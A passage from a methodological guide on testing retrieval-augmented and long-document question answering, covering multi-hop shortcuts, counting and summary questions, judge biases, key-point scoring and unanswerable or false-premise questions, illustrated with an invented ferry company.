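Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, brought the probe to newer models. They also generated 3,048 questions, called CRUMQs, that the system's own document collection cannot fully answer. Their pipeline has five steps:

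1. A language model extracts topics from a document collection and the user requests that come with it.
2. A program gathers up to 200 recent related articles per topic from news sites, PubMed and preprint servers.
3. The program cuts the documents into pieces and combines two to six of them, at least one from an outside article. A language model writes questions that draw on several pieces.
4. A search of the original collection checks each question. If the ten best results contain the answer, the question goes.
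5. A language model works through each question to count its steps, then checks that the passages are necessary and sufficient and that the answer is correct and unique.

For the probe, the researchers also supplied the outside articles, so the models had all the evidence. They compared CRUMQs with MultiHop-RAG, a set of 2,556 questions about news articles. The highest result was 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG and 23.6% on CRUMQs.

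It is easy to misread these percentages. When Liu and colleagues discuss their results, they describe them as shares of questions that models can answer through disconnected reasoning. Their definition, however, is a ratio of two average scores:

cheatability = F1 in the probe / F1 with all the evidence

A model that scores 60 F1 with all the evidence and 58 in the probe has a ratio of 96.7%, even though it did poorly on many of the questions. The MultiHop-RAG result therefore means that disconnected reasoning could account for nearly all of a model's score, which is still a serious problem for a multi-hop test.

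Models also scored low on CRUMQs when given all the evidence, which matters when interpreting its low ratio. None scored above 31.9 F1 on their answers, compared with up to 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG. Harder questions may explain some of the difference, but flawed questions or long answers that don't match the answer key word for word would also lower the score. Llama 3.3 70B wrote and checked the questions, and people reviewed only a subset of the checks.

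In a second experiment, the systems had only the original collection, so the right response was usually to abstain. Liu and colleagues compared CRUMQs with simpler questions from an earlier method called UAEval4RAG and report that leading models gave far fewer acceptable replies to CRUMQs. Their table supports this for two of the three models:

| Model | Acceptable replies, UAEval4RAG | Acceptable replies, CRUMQs |
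|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 28% |

Between 12% and 19% of the models' replies to CRUMQs matched the answer key, although the document collection was supposed to lack the answers. The researchers attribute these matches to what the models remembered from training. Basing a question on recent articles therefore doesn't guarantee that it is new to a model.

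### Current models with a passage missing

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, use a simpler check than the probe. They remove the evidence for one step at a time and see whether the model still gets the answer. For each question that the model answers correctly with all the evidence, they calculate

necessity rate = removals that lead to a wrong answer / all removals

and then average over the questions. At 100%, the model never gets the answer once any step's evidence is gone. At 0%, it can do without the evidence for any single step.

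DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max were tested on five datasets. Two of these, FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors, add false chains of facts to older multi-hop questions. The table gives averages for the three models.

| Dataset | Necessity rate | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy, other text removed | Accuracy, one step's evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
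| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text usually made little difference, so the loss of evidence caused most of the new errors. But even on MuSiQue, the models kept the right answer after nearly three quarters of the evidence removals.

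These figures don't show whether a model that answered without the evidence remembered the missing fact, found it in another passage or guessed from the remaining candidates. The models can evidently connect facts when a question requires it, which the original questions rarely did. When Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to remove the shortcuts, the necessity rate rose to 94.4%, and the models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly.

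The rebuilding has two main parts. First, the researchers give the people and things in the question and its evidence invented names, and they split some facts into two statements that a reader must combine. Second, they add complete paths to wrong answers. In their example, the right path leads from Evan Hale to his son, to a manuscript the son wrote, and to the museum that displays it. A competing path leads from Hale's nephew to another manuscript and another museum, so a model that only looks for a museum will find at least two.

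On a sample of 73 questions, the new names and split facts raised the necessity rate from 23% to 58%, and the competing paths then raised it to 91%. Average accuracy fell from 95% to 93% and then to 83%. The competing paths lower r in the earlier arithmetic because they give the last step more plausible answers. Models that fail to follow the chain also tend to follow a competing path instead. Across the 790 rebuilt questions, about two thirds of the wrong answers were those at the end of a competing path.

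*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) similarly combines invented facts with false chains, but keeps the real names in the question. The passages may therefore contradict what a model has learned about a real person or place. With true passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 59.1% of the questions exactly right. Invented facts reduced this to 50.9%, and false chains reduced it further to 47.7%. Some of the first drop may occur because the model tends not to accept false statements, a problem that also affects altered single-fact questions. Renaming the subject of the question, as Tao and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

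Carefully built multi-hop questions still separate recent models. Tao and colleagues placed 216 of them in long documents, with inputs of up to 575,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%, and the weakest of the 16 models 26.1%. On the multiple-choice questions from which these were developed, all 16 models scored between 58.3% and 72.2%. The new questions spread the models just as widely in multiple-choice form, so the format doesn't explain the wider range of scores.

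### Chains in long documents

In a long document, a model can fail a multi-hop question simply because it overlooks one of the facts it needs. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) placed the evidence at different positions among 18 documents and found that accuracy fell to the level of the least visible piece of evidence. The position of each fact mattered more than the distance between them. Models that reasoned step by step before answering were much more robust, and did as well on long, noisy inputs as they did when given only the passages containing the evidence.

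Xiang, Han and Ding (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested longer and more varied material. They generated 11,857 questions about 262 computer science papers, with evidence in text, tables and figures. Some questions form a chain, while others gather several facts in parallel. A model judge scored the answers from 0 to 5. ChatGPT-5 had the best overall score, but its results varied with the kind of question and the location of the evidence:

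| Property | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of question | Cause and effect, 4.77 | Comparison, 3.69 |
| Furthest page with evidence | Pages 1–2, 4.69 | Pages 11–20, 3.88 |
| Main form of evidence | Text, 4.63 | Tables, 4.10 |
| Number of steps | Two, 4.43 | Three or more, 4.42 |

The number of steps made almost no difference to difficulty. Comparison questions were the hardest, even though a system can search for their facts in parallel. They mostly involve numbers, so they may be hard partly for the same reason that tables are. To compare two results from a paper, a model has to pick the right row and column twice and check that both numbers measure the same thing.

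Adding a search step made the results much worse. When Gemini 3 received only the three pages that best matched the question, its overall score fell from 3.99 to 2.29, and its score on comparisons fell from 3.22 to 1.00. The system searched only once, so it couldn't use a fact from one page to find another, and three pages are too few for some of the questions. The drop reflects the limits of this search method more than those of Gemini 3.

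Chain length matters more when a model has to choose and carry out each step itself. *VAKRA* (2026) tests chains in which one software tool's output determines which tool the model should use next and what input to give it. Every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half its accuracy as the chains grew longer.

### Checking a multi-hop question

A person should first answer each question from its gold passages, because two sound single-hop questions can combine into a bad one. Tao and colleagues removed seven faulty questions from a sample of 80 MuSiQue questions. One was "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" The answer key names Ahmad Shah Qajar, but all nine models they tried answered "Mahmoud Mirza", who is also a child of that father. Automatic checks can miss bad questions. In *AgentHop* (2026), a test about connected scientific papers, seven people reviewed the 1,078 questions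 that had passed the earlier filters, and the team removed 35.

Three further checks show whether a sound question needs all its steps:

1. Remove each gold passage in turn, and ask the model for its best guess. If the question works as planned, the model should rarely get the answer. For comparison, remove an irrelevant passage of similar length.
2. Add distractors of the same type as each gold passage, preferably enough to form a complete path to a wrong answer. Make sure that none of them creates a second right answer.
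3. Ask each sub-question separately, in a new conversation and with the same documents.

For the ferry question, the first check would reveal that a model without the fleet register can guess between the two intervals and get the right answer, "every six months", half the time. A low necessity rate here is a reason to change the question, regardless of what it shows about the model.

For the second check, the tester could add the report on the Marsund route, which names the *Torun*. A model that picks the wrong route will then go from the *Torun* to 2019, and then to a yearly inspection. A notice about life rafts, with different intervals for ships of different ages, would add a distractor at the last step. A second report that assigns another ship to the Halden route would make the question ambiguous, because both ships would fit.

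The third check helps to interpret individual answers:

| Sub-questions | Multi-hop answer right | Multi-hop answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All right | The model may have followed the chain. | The model had the facts but didn't choose or combine them correctly. |
| At least one wrong | The model probably used a shortcut, its memory or a guess. | A missing fact may explain the error. |

Yun and colleagues give an example of a model that answered a multi-hop question correctly but failed one of its sub-questions. The model correctly named the county where Mark Dismore was born, but when they asked where he was born, it said the question was unanswerable. It had apparently picked the county from a paragraph about a town in Indiana without connecting the town to Dismore. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes research on the reverse problem, known as the "compositionality gap",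 in which models answer both single-fact questions correctly but fail the two-hop question that combines them.

Writing sub-questions and intermediate answers takes time. For *Omanic* (2026), annotators spent more than 300 hours on 967 four-step questions. Designers who build their questions from single-hop ones, as in MuSiQue, already have the sub-questions.

In a system with a search step, testers can also use the sub-questions to find where a failure occurred. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) did this for 6,404 steps in MuSiQue. At each step, a model judge decided whether the passages found so far answered the sub-question. The judge didn't see the expected answer, which might have influenced its decision. This method separates searches that miss the gold passage from those that find it but lack the needed fact. For example, a search might return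 the part of the fleet register that lists the *Sella*'s engines but not the part with its year of construction. A tester who only checks whether the register is among the results would wrongly count that search as a success.

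## Questions that ask for a summary or a complete list

Suppose the ferry company also keeps 240 passenger complaints from 2025, and a manager wants to know how many concern delays. It is easy to decide whether one complaint concerns a delay. Unlike the steps of a multi-hop question, these decisions don't depend on each other, so a model can make them in any order. The hard part is covering all the complaints and keeping track. If a model judges each complaint correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge all 240 correctly only about 9% of the time (0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.09).

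When a model counts the complaints in a document, it may get the right total even if it wrongly includes one complaint and leaves out another. A tester who also asks for the list of complaints will notice these errors.

Questions with many-part answers cover three different tasks:

- **Summarising one passage.** The model has all the material in front of it and only has to choose what to keep.
- **Collecting every instance.** The model must find all the items that fit a description and list or count them. There is one right answer, though finding it may take a person days.
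- **Describing a whole collection.** "What were passengers' main complaints in 2025?" has no answer anywhere in the text, and two careful readers could give different good ones.

### Typical failures

The most common failure is omission, which is hard to notice because an incomplete list looks just like a complete one. The opposite error is double counting, which can happen when a passenger sends the same complaint by email and by web form, or when the system cuts one complaint into two pieces and counts both. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) describes a way to avoid counting split items twice. Several copies of a model each read one stretch of the document, and each copy handles only the items that start in its stretch, reading past the end if the last one is incomplete.

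A model may also give too much weight to the start of a text. For example, when asked for the main complaints in a set of emails, it may list those in the first 30. The tester can check for this by reversing the order of the documents and comparing the two summaries.

The last failure is a generality, such as "passengers value punctuality and clear communication". This is probably true of every ferry company, and a model could write it without reading the complaints. Running the question in the no-document condition shows how much of an answer is generic.

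### Why the best-matching passages are not enough

If 40 complaints concern delays and the search returns ten passages, even a perfect search finds only a quarter of the complaints. A search that returns 60 passages could find all 40, but at least 20 of the passages would be about something else. The search results also don't show whether any relevant complaints are still missing.

A search engine looks for passages that resemble the question, and a question about themes may have no good match. For example, a passenger's email describes that passenger's own complaint, not the "main complaints" across all the emails. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Local to Global* that a system may present a sample of retrieved facts as if it were a summary of the whole collection.

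*Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on more than 13,000 questions about some 2,000 résumés. The questions require counting, sorting, or finding the highest or the top few, and 42.6% of them need more than 20 documents. The best existing method scored 1.51 F1 out of 100. The paper's own system retrieved whole documents, filtered them with a language model, and left the counting and sorting to ordinary programs, but it scored only 6.63. Both methods used a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, and their scores are too low to show much about which is better.

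#### HawkBench

A method that suits lookups can be a poor choice for summaries. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *HawkBench*, compared methods on 1,600 questions about 229 textbooks, papers, contracts, financial reports and novels. The questions have four levels:

1. The question names what it is about, and the text states the answer.
2. The question describes its subject without naming it, as in "the company that proposed MLA".
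3. The question calls for an explanation that draws on several parts of the text.
4. The question calls for an overall account, such as how recent techniques have affected a research field.

The same small model, Qwen2.5 7B, wrote all the answers, so the results compare ways of supplying text.

| What the model receives | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five best-matching passages | 57.5 | 38.6 | 27.3 | 18.3 |
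| Passages found by splitting up the question (RQRAG) | 73.6 | 46.8 | 28.6 | 17.4 |
| The full text | 12.9 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 33.2 |
| Material from a graph of people, things and relations (GraphRAG) | 57.4 | 37.0 | 32.5 | 28.7 |
| Material found with a memory of the whole text (MemoRAG) | 50.2 | 37.3 | 34.1 | 35.0 |

Splitting up the question gave the best scores at the first two levels and the worst at the fourth. A company that chose its search method by testing it on lookup questions would therefore choose a poor one for summaries. Scores can be compared only within a column, between the first two levels, or between the last two, because the first two levels are scored by word overlap and the last two by comparing sentences.

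### Counting and collecting over long inputs

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) builds long documents from thousands of short items, such as text messages that are either spam or not. Each item has a date and a user, but no label. The questions concern the most common label, the number of items with a given label, differences between users, or changes over time. The researchers removed items that two modest models both labelled wrongly, to keep the individual judgments easy.

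Most models scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens. To find out why, Bertsch and colleagues put the correct label next to every item. This raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty came from finding the relevant items and adding them up.

A second part of the test uses transcripts of a *Dungeons & Dragons* show whose dice rolls and spells fans had counted by hand. On this part, a system that let GPT-5 search the transcript up to five times scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 with the full text.

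In 2026, Sandlund ran GPT-5.4 on Oolong's first part and on RULER, an older test that consists mostly of finding hidden facts:

| Input length in tokens | RULER | Oolong | Random answers on Oolong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.954 | 0.718 | 0.226 |
| 40,000 | 0.954 | 0.600 | 0.184 |
| 160,000 | 0.929 | 0.556 | 0.191 |
| 320,000 | 0.954 | 0.479 | 0.161 |

Each Oolong score is based on only 30 questions, but the overall decline is clear. A model that is good at finding single facts in a long text may therefore still be unreliable at counting items in it.

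Part of the decline probably comes from the scoring. Oolong gives partial credit for a number according to its distance from the right one:

score = 0.75^|right number − model's number|

A model that answers 19 when the right number is 20 scores 0.75. If it answers 380 when the right number is 400, it has missed the same 5% of the items but scores only 0.003. Counts grow with the length of the input, so the same rate of error lowers the score more in a long document. A tester who cares about proportions should score the percentage error instead.

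#### Models that don't answer

Some models score low because they leave many questions unanswered. On inputs of about 256,000 tokens, Bertsch and colleagues found that GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, while GPT-5.2 attempted 32% and got 52.8% of those right. Overall, GPT-5 answered about 37% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 about 17%. Gemini 3 Pro gave no answer to 45% of the questions at that length because it reached its token limit while reasoning. Users need to know why a model's score is low, since a higher token limit might fix Gemini 3 Pro's problem but not GPT-5.2's.

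#### Splitting up the work

Systems that divide the document do much better. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026), GPT-5 writes a program that sends entries to separate copies of the model and combines their results. This system scored 81.4% on 199 Oolong questions, compared with 59.2% for GPT-5 reading everything at once. Some of the inputs run to 4 million tokens, more than GPT-5 can take in, which must explain part of the gap. The system averaged 69% on questions with numerical answers and about 87% on questions whose answer is a label or a user.

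The same pattern holds for a stronger model. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 on its own scored below 20 out of 100 on the longest inputs, while two coding agents that used it averaged 70.3 and 74.8 over all lengths. A score on this kind of question therefore measures the model and its tools together. If staff will paste documents into a chat window, the tester should test that setup rather than an agent.

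Ehrlich and Blackman also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the data. In one case, it matched 3,182 items to a public dataset and took the count from the published labels. They excluded such cases for the agents but couldn't check for them when the model worked without an agent, because they had no record of its reasoning. Recognition would not be a problem with complaints from the ferry company's own files.

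#### Lists instead of counts

Two newer tests require the model to list the items themselves. OOLONG-Pairs, a set of 20 tasks in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), uses Oolong's data but requires the model to list every pair of entries that meets a condition. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) has 362 questions about 45 research papers, with up to 29 correct answers per question.

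A list needs two scores, one for the right items it includes and one for the wrong items it leaves out. An older test shows what happens with only the first. For *FanOutQA*, students wrote 1,034 questions that each need at least five Wikipedia articles, such as which of the five best-selling video games has no physical combat. Zhu, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *FanOutQA*, scored answers in two ways:

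- loose score = share of the expected words or phrases that appear in the answer
- strict score = 1 if all of them appear, and 0 otherwise

Neither score penalises extra items. A model can therefore pass the video game question by naming all five games, and any question about which ships are old by copying the ferry company's whole fleet register.

Scoring answers by matching text can also be too strict. Human volunteers got a loose score of 68.5%, but 84.7% when the researchers checked the same answers by hand. The program had rejected answers with typing errors and variants such as "two" for "2".

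### Themes of a whole collection

GraphRAG, which Edge and colleagues introduced in 2024, processes a collection of documents before anyone asks a question. A language model extracts people, places, organisations and the relations between them from every piece of text. A program then groups the closely connected ones, and the model summarises each group. To answer a question, the model writes a partial answer from each summary and then combines the partial answers.

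The researchers tested GraphRAG on podcast transcripts (1 million tokens) and news articles (1.7 million tokens). For each collection, they used a language model to invent five users, five tasks per user and five questions per task, for a total of 125 questions. There was no answer key, so a model judge compared pairs of answers. It rated GraphRAG's answers more comprehensive than those from ordinary search in 72% to 83% of comparisons. As a control, the judge also compared the answers on directness, and ordinary search won, as the researchers had expected. If GraphRAG had won on every quality, the judge might simply have favored its style.

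Edge and colleagues also counted the factual claims in each answer. On the news articles, GraphRAG's answers averaged between 32 and 34 claims, while answers from ordinary search averaged 25. But they didn't check whether the documents supported the claims, so a system that invents facts would score well on this measure. It is also unclear whether the graph caused the difference, because a simpler method that summarises all the source text in pieces, without a graph, produced about as many claims.

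Later work suggests caution about such wins. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) re-examined a comparison in which LightRAG, another graph-based system, had beaten ordinary search by 72% to 28%. They showed the judge the two answers in both orders, made them similar in length and repeated the trials. Ordinary search then came out slightly ahead. Equalising length may overcorrect if one answer is longer because it covers more. But the order alone could shift the result by more than 30 points, even when both answers came from the same system. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often strongly favoured whichever summary came first, and recommends averaging both orders.

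The questions can also be flawed. When a model writes them from a vague description of the collection, some have little to do with the documents. One question generated for a *Harry Potter* novel was about which quantitative methods can predict box office success.

Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED*, a set of testing tools from 2025, deals with some of these problems. It generates narrow and broad questions based on either the data or users' tasks, and shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders. On 200 questions about 1,397 health news articles, Microsoft's LazyGraphRAG won all 96 comparisons with other methods. It also had higher win rates than a search method that filled a context window of a million tokens. Microsoft developed both the test and the winning system, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence.

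Even a fair win rate is limited because it only compares answers with each other. If the complaints contain 20 themes, and one answer covers three and the other covers five, the second wins easily but is still a poor summary.

Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) measured coverage directly in *Summary of a Haystack*. They planted known insights in generated documents, then scored how many of these a summary included and whether it cited the right documents. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 20% without a search step. Those models are long out of date, but the method still works. The ferry company could add a made-up complaint about a slippery gangway to 12 of its 240 emails, reword it each time, and check whether the summary mentions it.

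### Scoring by key points

For a real collection, the tester can list the points that a good answer should contain. Suppose the question is what the ferry company's three original documents contain about the Halden route and its ship. The list might have five points:

1. The *Sella* serves the route.
2. The route carried 410,000 passengers in 2025.
3. It carried 380,000 in 2024.
4. The *Sella* dates from 2011.
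5. Its evacuation slides need inspection every six months.

Two scores then measure different things:

- coverage = key points in the answer / all key points
- support = claims that the documents support / all claims in the answer

A short answer might read, "The *Sella* serves the Halden route, which carried 410,000 passengers in 2025." It contains two claims, both correct, and covers two of the five points.

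A longer summary might be: "The *Sella*, which dates from 2011, serves the Halden route. Lower fares and a new timetable helped to raise passenger numbers from 380,000 in 2024 to 410,000 in 2025. The company plans to replace the ship by 2030 with an electric ferry." It covers four points, but four of its eight claims have no support: the two reasons for the growth, the date of the replacement and the electric ferry.

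| Answer | Coverage | Support | Average of the two | F1 of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Long | 80% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The long answer scores higher on coverage and the short one on support. Which ranks higher overall depends on how the two scores are combined. The short answer has the higher average, but the long one has the higher F1, which is lower when the two scores are far apart. HawkBench calls its sentence score S-F1, but it is a plain average. It is safer to report coverage and support separately and to set a minimum for support, since a reader can't tell which half of the long answer to believe.

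The tester should check claims against the documents rather than the list of key points. Otherwise, a true statement missing from the list counts as an error. HawkBench has this weakness because it compares each sentence with a reference answer.

Padding can also raise the support score. If the long answer added four safe remarks, such as "the ship carries passengers", its support would rise from 50% to 67%. One remedy is to ignore claims that would be true of any ferry company. The tester also needs a rule for splitting sentences into claims, because counting the two reasons for growth as one claim would change the score.

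### Why similarity to a reference answer misleads

Comparing an answer's words with a reference text takes less work than checking its claims, but it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "The Halden route carried 410,000 passengers in 2025 and 380,000 in 2024." If a model swaps the two figures, every word still matches, so the answer gets a perfect F1 score even though both facts are wrong. The answer "Ridership grew by 30,000 in 2025, reaching 410,000" is correct but scores 0.30.

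Newer measures compare numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. This helps with synonyms, but it mostly measures whether the texts have the same subject, so two paragraphs on one subject tend to score as similar even if they disagree on details. Fensore and colleagues used such a measure in HieraRAG, which may be why questions that compare concepts scored higher than those that copy an exact phrase (0.766 against 0.619).

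Comparing summary questions with phrase questions supports the same conclusion. The search did worse for questions that call for a condensed summary (0.349 against 0.513), yet their answers scored higher (0.725 against 0.647). The summaries may really have been better, but a measure that rewards staying on the subject would produce the same result.

The choice of measure can also change which system scores higher. On HawkBench's fourth level, GraphRAG scored higher than the full text on ROUGE-L, which measures the word sequences two texts share, by 20.6 to 16.9. The full text scored higher on the sentence score, by 33.2 to 28.7.

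### When people disagree about what belongs in a summary

A list of key points depends on who writes it. The ferry company's safety officer would put the slide inspections first, while its accountant might leave them out. Even across questions of all kinds, the two annotators in HieraRAG agreed only moderately on whether answers were correct (kappa = 0.47). In HawkBench, annotators edited 3.5% of the model-written answers at the first level and 40.6% at the fourth, and they discarded many more drafts at the fourth level than at the first.

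Giving the question a purpose and a length removes some of the disagreement. "What should an inspector know about the Halden route's ship, in two sentences?" leaves less room for opinion than "Tell me about the Halden route."

For the rest, several people can write lists independently, and each point can count in proportion to the number of people who listed it. Suppose all five people list the ship and the 2025 passenger figure, four list the inspections, three the year of construction and two the 2024 figure. The short answer covers ten of these 19 votes, so its coverage rises from 40% to 53%, while the long answer's stays at about 79%. Points that only one person lists are best treated as optional, so that including or omitting them doesn't affect an answer's score.

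Not every point should be decided by a vote. If leaving out an inspection date could put passengers at risk, the tester should make that date a required point, even if only the safety officer thought of it.

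## Unanswerable and false-premise questions

When a user asks for something the documents don't contain, a model may invent an answer. A test can check for this with questions that have no supported answer, but the scores are easy to misread. A model that declines every question gets a perfect score on these questions, and a sensible reply can fail if the test's designers wanted a different kind of refusal.

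### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers often call these questions "adversarial," but the word can refer to a passage with distracting text added, a question that only looks answerable, or a question with a false premise. A score for "adversarial questions" means little unless the reader knows which of these the test contains.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added distracting text to SQuAD, where every question has an answer in its paragraph. In one paragraph, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. They added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model that had correctly answered "John Elway" then answered "Jeff Dean".

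Their main method produced such sentences in four steps:

1. A program changed names, numbers and other words in the question, so that a statement about the changed version would not contradict the right answer.
2. It chose a fake answer of the same type as the real one.
3. It combined the changed question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed unsuitable sentences, and the program kept the one that misled the tested model most.

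Adding a sentence to the passage lowered the average score of 16 models from 75.4 to 36.4 F1. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because the method counts the worst result from several versions of each question. When the added sentence was chosen at random, people scored 89.2. The models are long out of date, and a tester today would call the added sentence a distractor. The question can still be answered, so a model that abstains has made a mistake.

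For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues kept the paragraphs unchanged and had people write questions that the paragraphs could not answer. The best of the three models tested scored 66.3 F1, compared with 89.5 for people. Abstaining every time would have scored 48.9, because about half of the test questions had no answer. When models or people wrongly answered one of the unanswerable questions, about half the time they gave the exact tempting answer that the question writer had in mind. Models soon improved, and a 2019 system reached 83 F1, according to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021).

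The researchers also sorted 100 of the unanswerable questions by hand:

| How the question differs from the paragraph | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It asks for something the paragraph doesn't cover | 24% | The paragraph links a bacterium to the Black Death. Who discovered the bacterium? |
| Another name, number or date | 21% | The paragraph has a sea-level projection from a third report. What did the fourth project? |
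| An opposite word | 20% | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread. Whose extinction made them decline? |
| An incompatible description | 15% | A broadcaster dropped a charge for some subscribers. What did it give everyone for free? |
| An added or removed negation | 9% | Hospital pharmacies outsource some work. What have they never outsourced? |
| None, since the paragraph has the answer | 7% | |
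| A condition that nothing meets | 4% | An army retreated to a city and stayed. After which battle did it leave for good? |

The rainforest question has the false premise that the forests declined, but according to the paragraph, they spread. SQuAD 2.0 gives full credit for abstaining, but a person who believes the premise would learn more from a correction.

### Why a question has no answer

Real users ask unanswerable questions without trying to trick anyone. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 of them in six languages. Some were unanswerable because the search had missed an article with the answer or because the answer needed several sources. Others were too vague or had a false premise.

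These causes call for different responses, as the ferry company's documents show:

| Cause | Question | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| The documents lack the fact | How many vehicles did the Halden route carry in 2025? | The documents give passenger numbers but no figure for vehicles. |
| One link is missing (here, the fleet register) | How often do the evacuation slides on the Halden route's ship need inspection? | The *Sella* serves the route, but the documents don't give its age. The interval is six months for ships built before 2015 and a year for others. |
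| The premise is false | Why did passenger numbers on the Halden route fall in 2025? | They rose, from 380,000 to 410,000. |
| The question is underspecified | How often do the slides need inspection? | Every six months on the *Sella* and once a year on the *Torun*. |
| Nobody knows the answer | How many passengers will the Halden route carry in 2050? | Nobody can know yet. The latest figure is 410,000, for 2025. |

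With two ships, answering for both is quicker than asking which one the user means. With 200 ships, the model should ask.

A correction should claim no more than the documents support. If a user asks why the company banned dogs and the documents never mention dogs, the model should reply that it found no such ban. Saying that dogs are welcome would be the same mistake as answering "no" to a yes/no question because the documents don't mention the subject.

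The reason a question can't be answered also determines what a system should do next. Another search may find a missing fact or link, but it won't show which ship the user has in mind. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 models could tell a flawed question from one that was too hard for them. On factual questions asked without documents, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 F1 at recognising flawed questions but only 29.0 at recognising its own limits. A model that confuses the two may ask the user to clarify a clear question when it should search again.

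### Why unanswerable questions need answerable twins

If a test contains only unanswerable questions, a program that always replies "The documents don't give the answer" will score 100%. The test therefore needs answerable questions too. They should resemble the unanswerable ones so closely that a model can't tell them apart by style or subject.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) used an early form of matching, combining 1,032 unanswerable questions with 2,337 answerable ones that a program had chosen for their similar meaning. However, the unanswerable questions came from websites such as Quora and the answerable ones from existing datasets, so differences in style could still reveal which questions were unanswerable.

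An unanswerable question and its answerable twin should differ in one detail, as in "How many passengers did the Halden route carry in 2025?" and "How many vehicles did the Halden route carry in 2025?" A tester can also keep the question the same and remove the sentence that answers it from the document, as MuSiQue does with whole paragraphs.

Two rates then describe a model's errors:

- false abstention rate = abstentions on answerable questions / all answerable questions
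- false commitment rate = answers to unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions

The next table applies them to five invented models and 100 questions of each kind. The fourth column shows how much more often a model abstains when there is no answer.

| Model | False abstention | False commitment | Rise in abstention | Right responses out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 100% | 0% | 0 points | 100 |
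| Always answers | 0% | 100% | 0 points | 90 |
| Flips a coin to decide | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 95 |
| Cautious | 30% | 15% | 55 points | 151 |
| Bold | 5% | 40% | 55 points | 148 |

The first three models' responses do not depend on whether an answer exists. The cautious and bold models distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions equally well, but they make opposite mistakes, which cannot be seen from their nearly equal totals.

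Neither rate includes wrong answers to answerable questions. Here, the cautious model gives 66 right and 4 wrong answers to those questions, and the bold model gives 88 right and 7 wrong. A tester needs to report these numbers too.

### Removing the right option

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for pairs of this kind. Its test, ArcticAbstain, has 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research papers. In one version of each question, the options are the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". In the other version, a fourth wrong answer replaces the right one, so the model should abstain. Each wrong answer had to contradict the source paper, because a claim the paper never mentions could still be true.

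Eight models answered both versions three times, with reasoning effort set to high. The table shows how often they abstained.

| Model | Right option present | Right option removed | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
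| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 points. After a correction for testing eight models at once, the rise was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models differed far more in their general willingness to answer, with false abstention rates from 0% to 63%.

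The models received the answer options but not the source papers, so the test is not document-grounded. A model that hasn't learned a finding can't detect that the options omit it. If the correct option is present and such a model abstains, the abstention is honest, but the test counts it as a false abstention.

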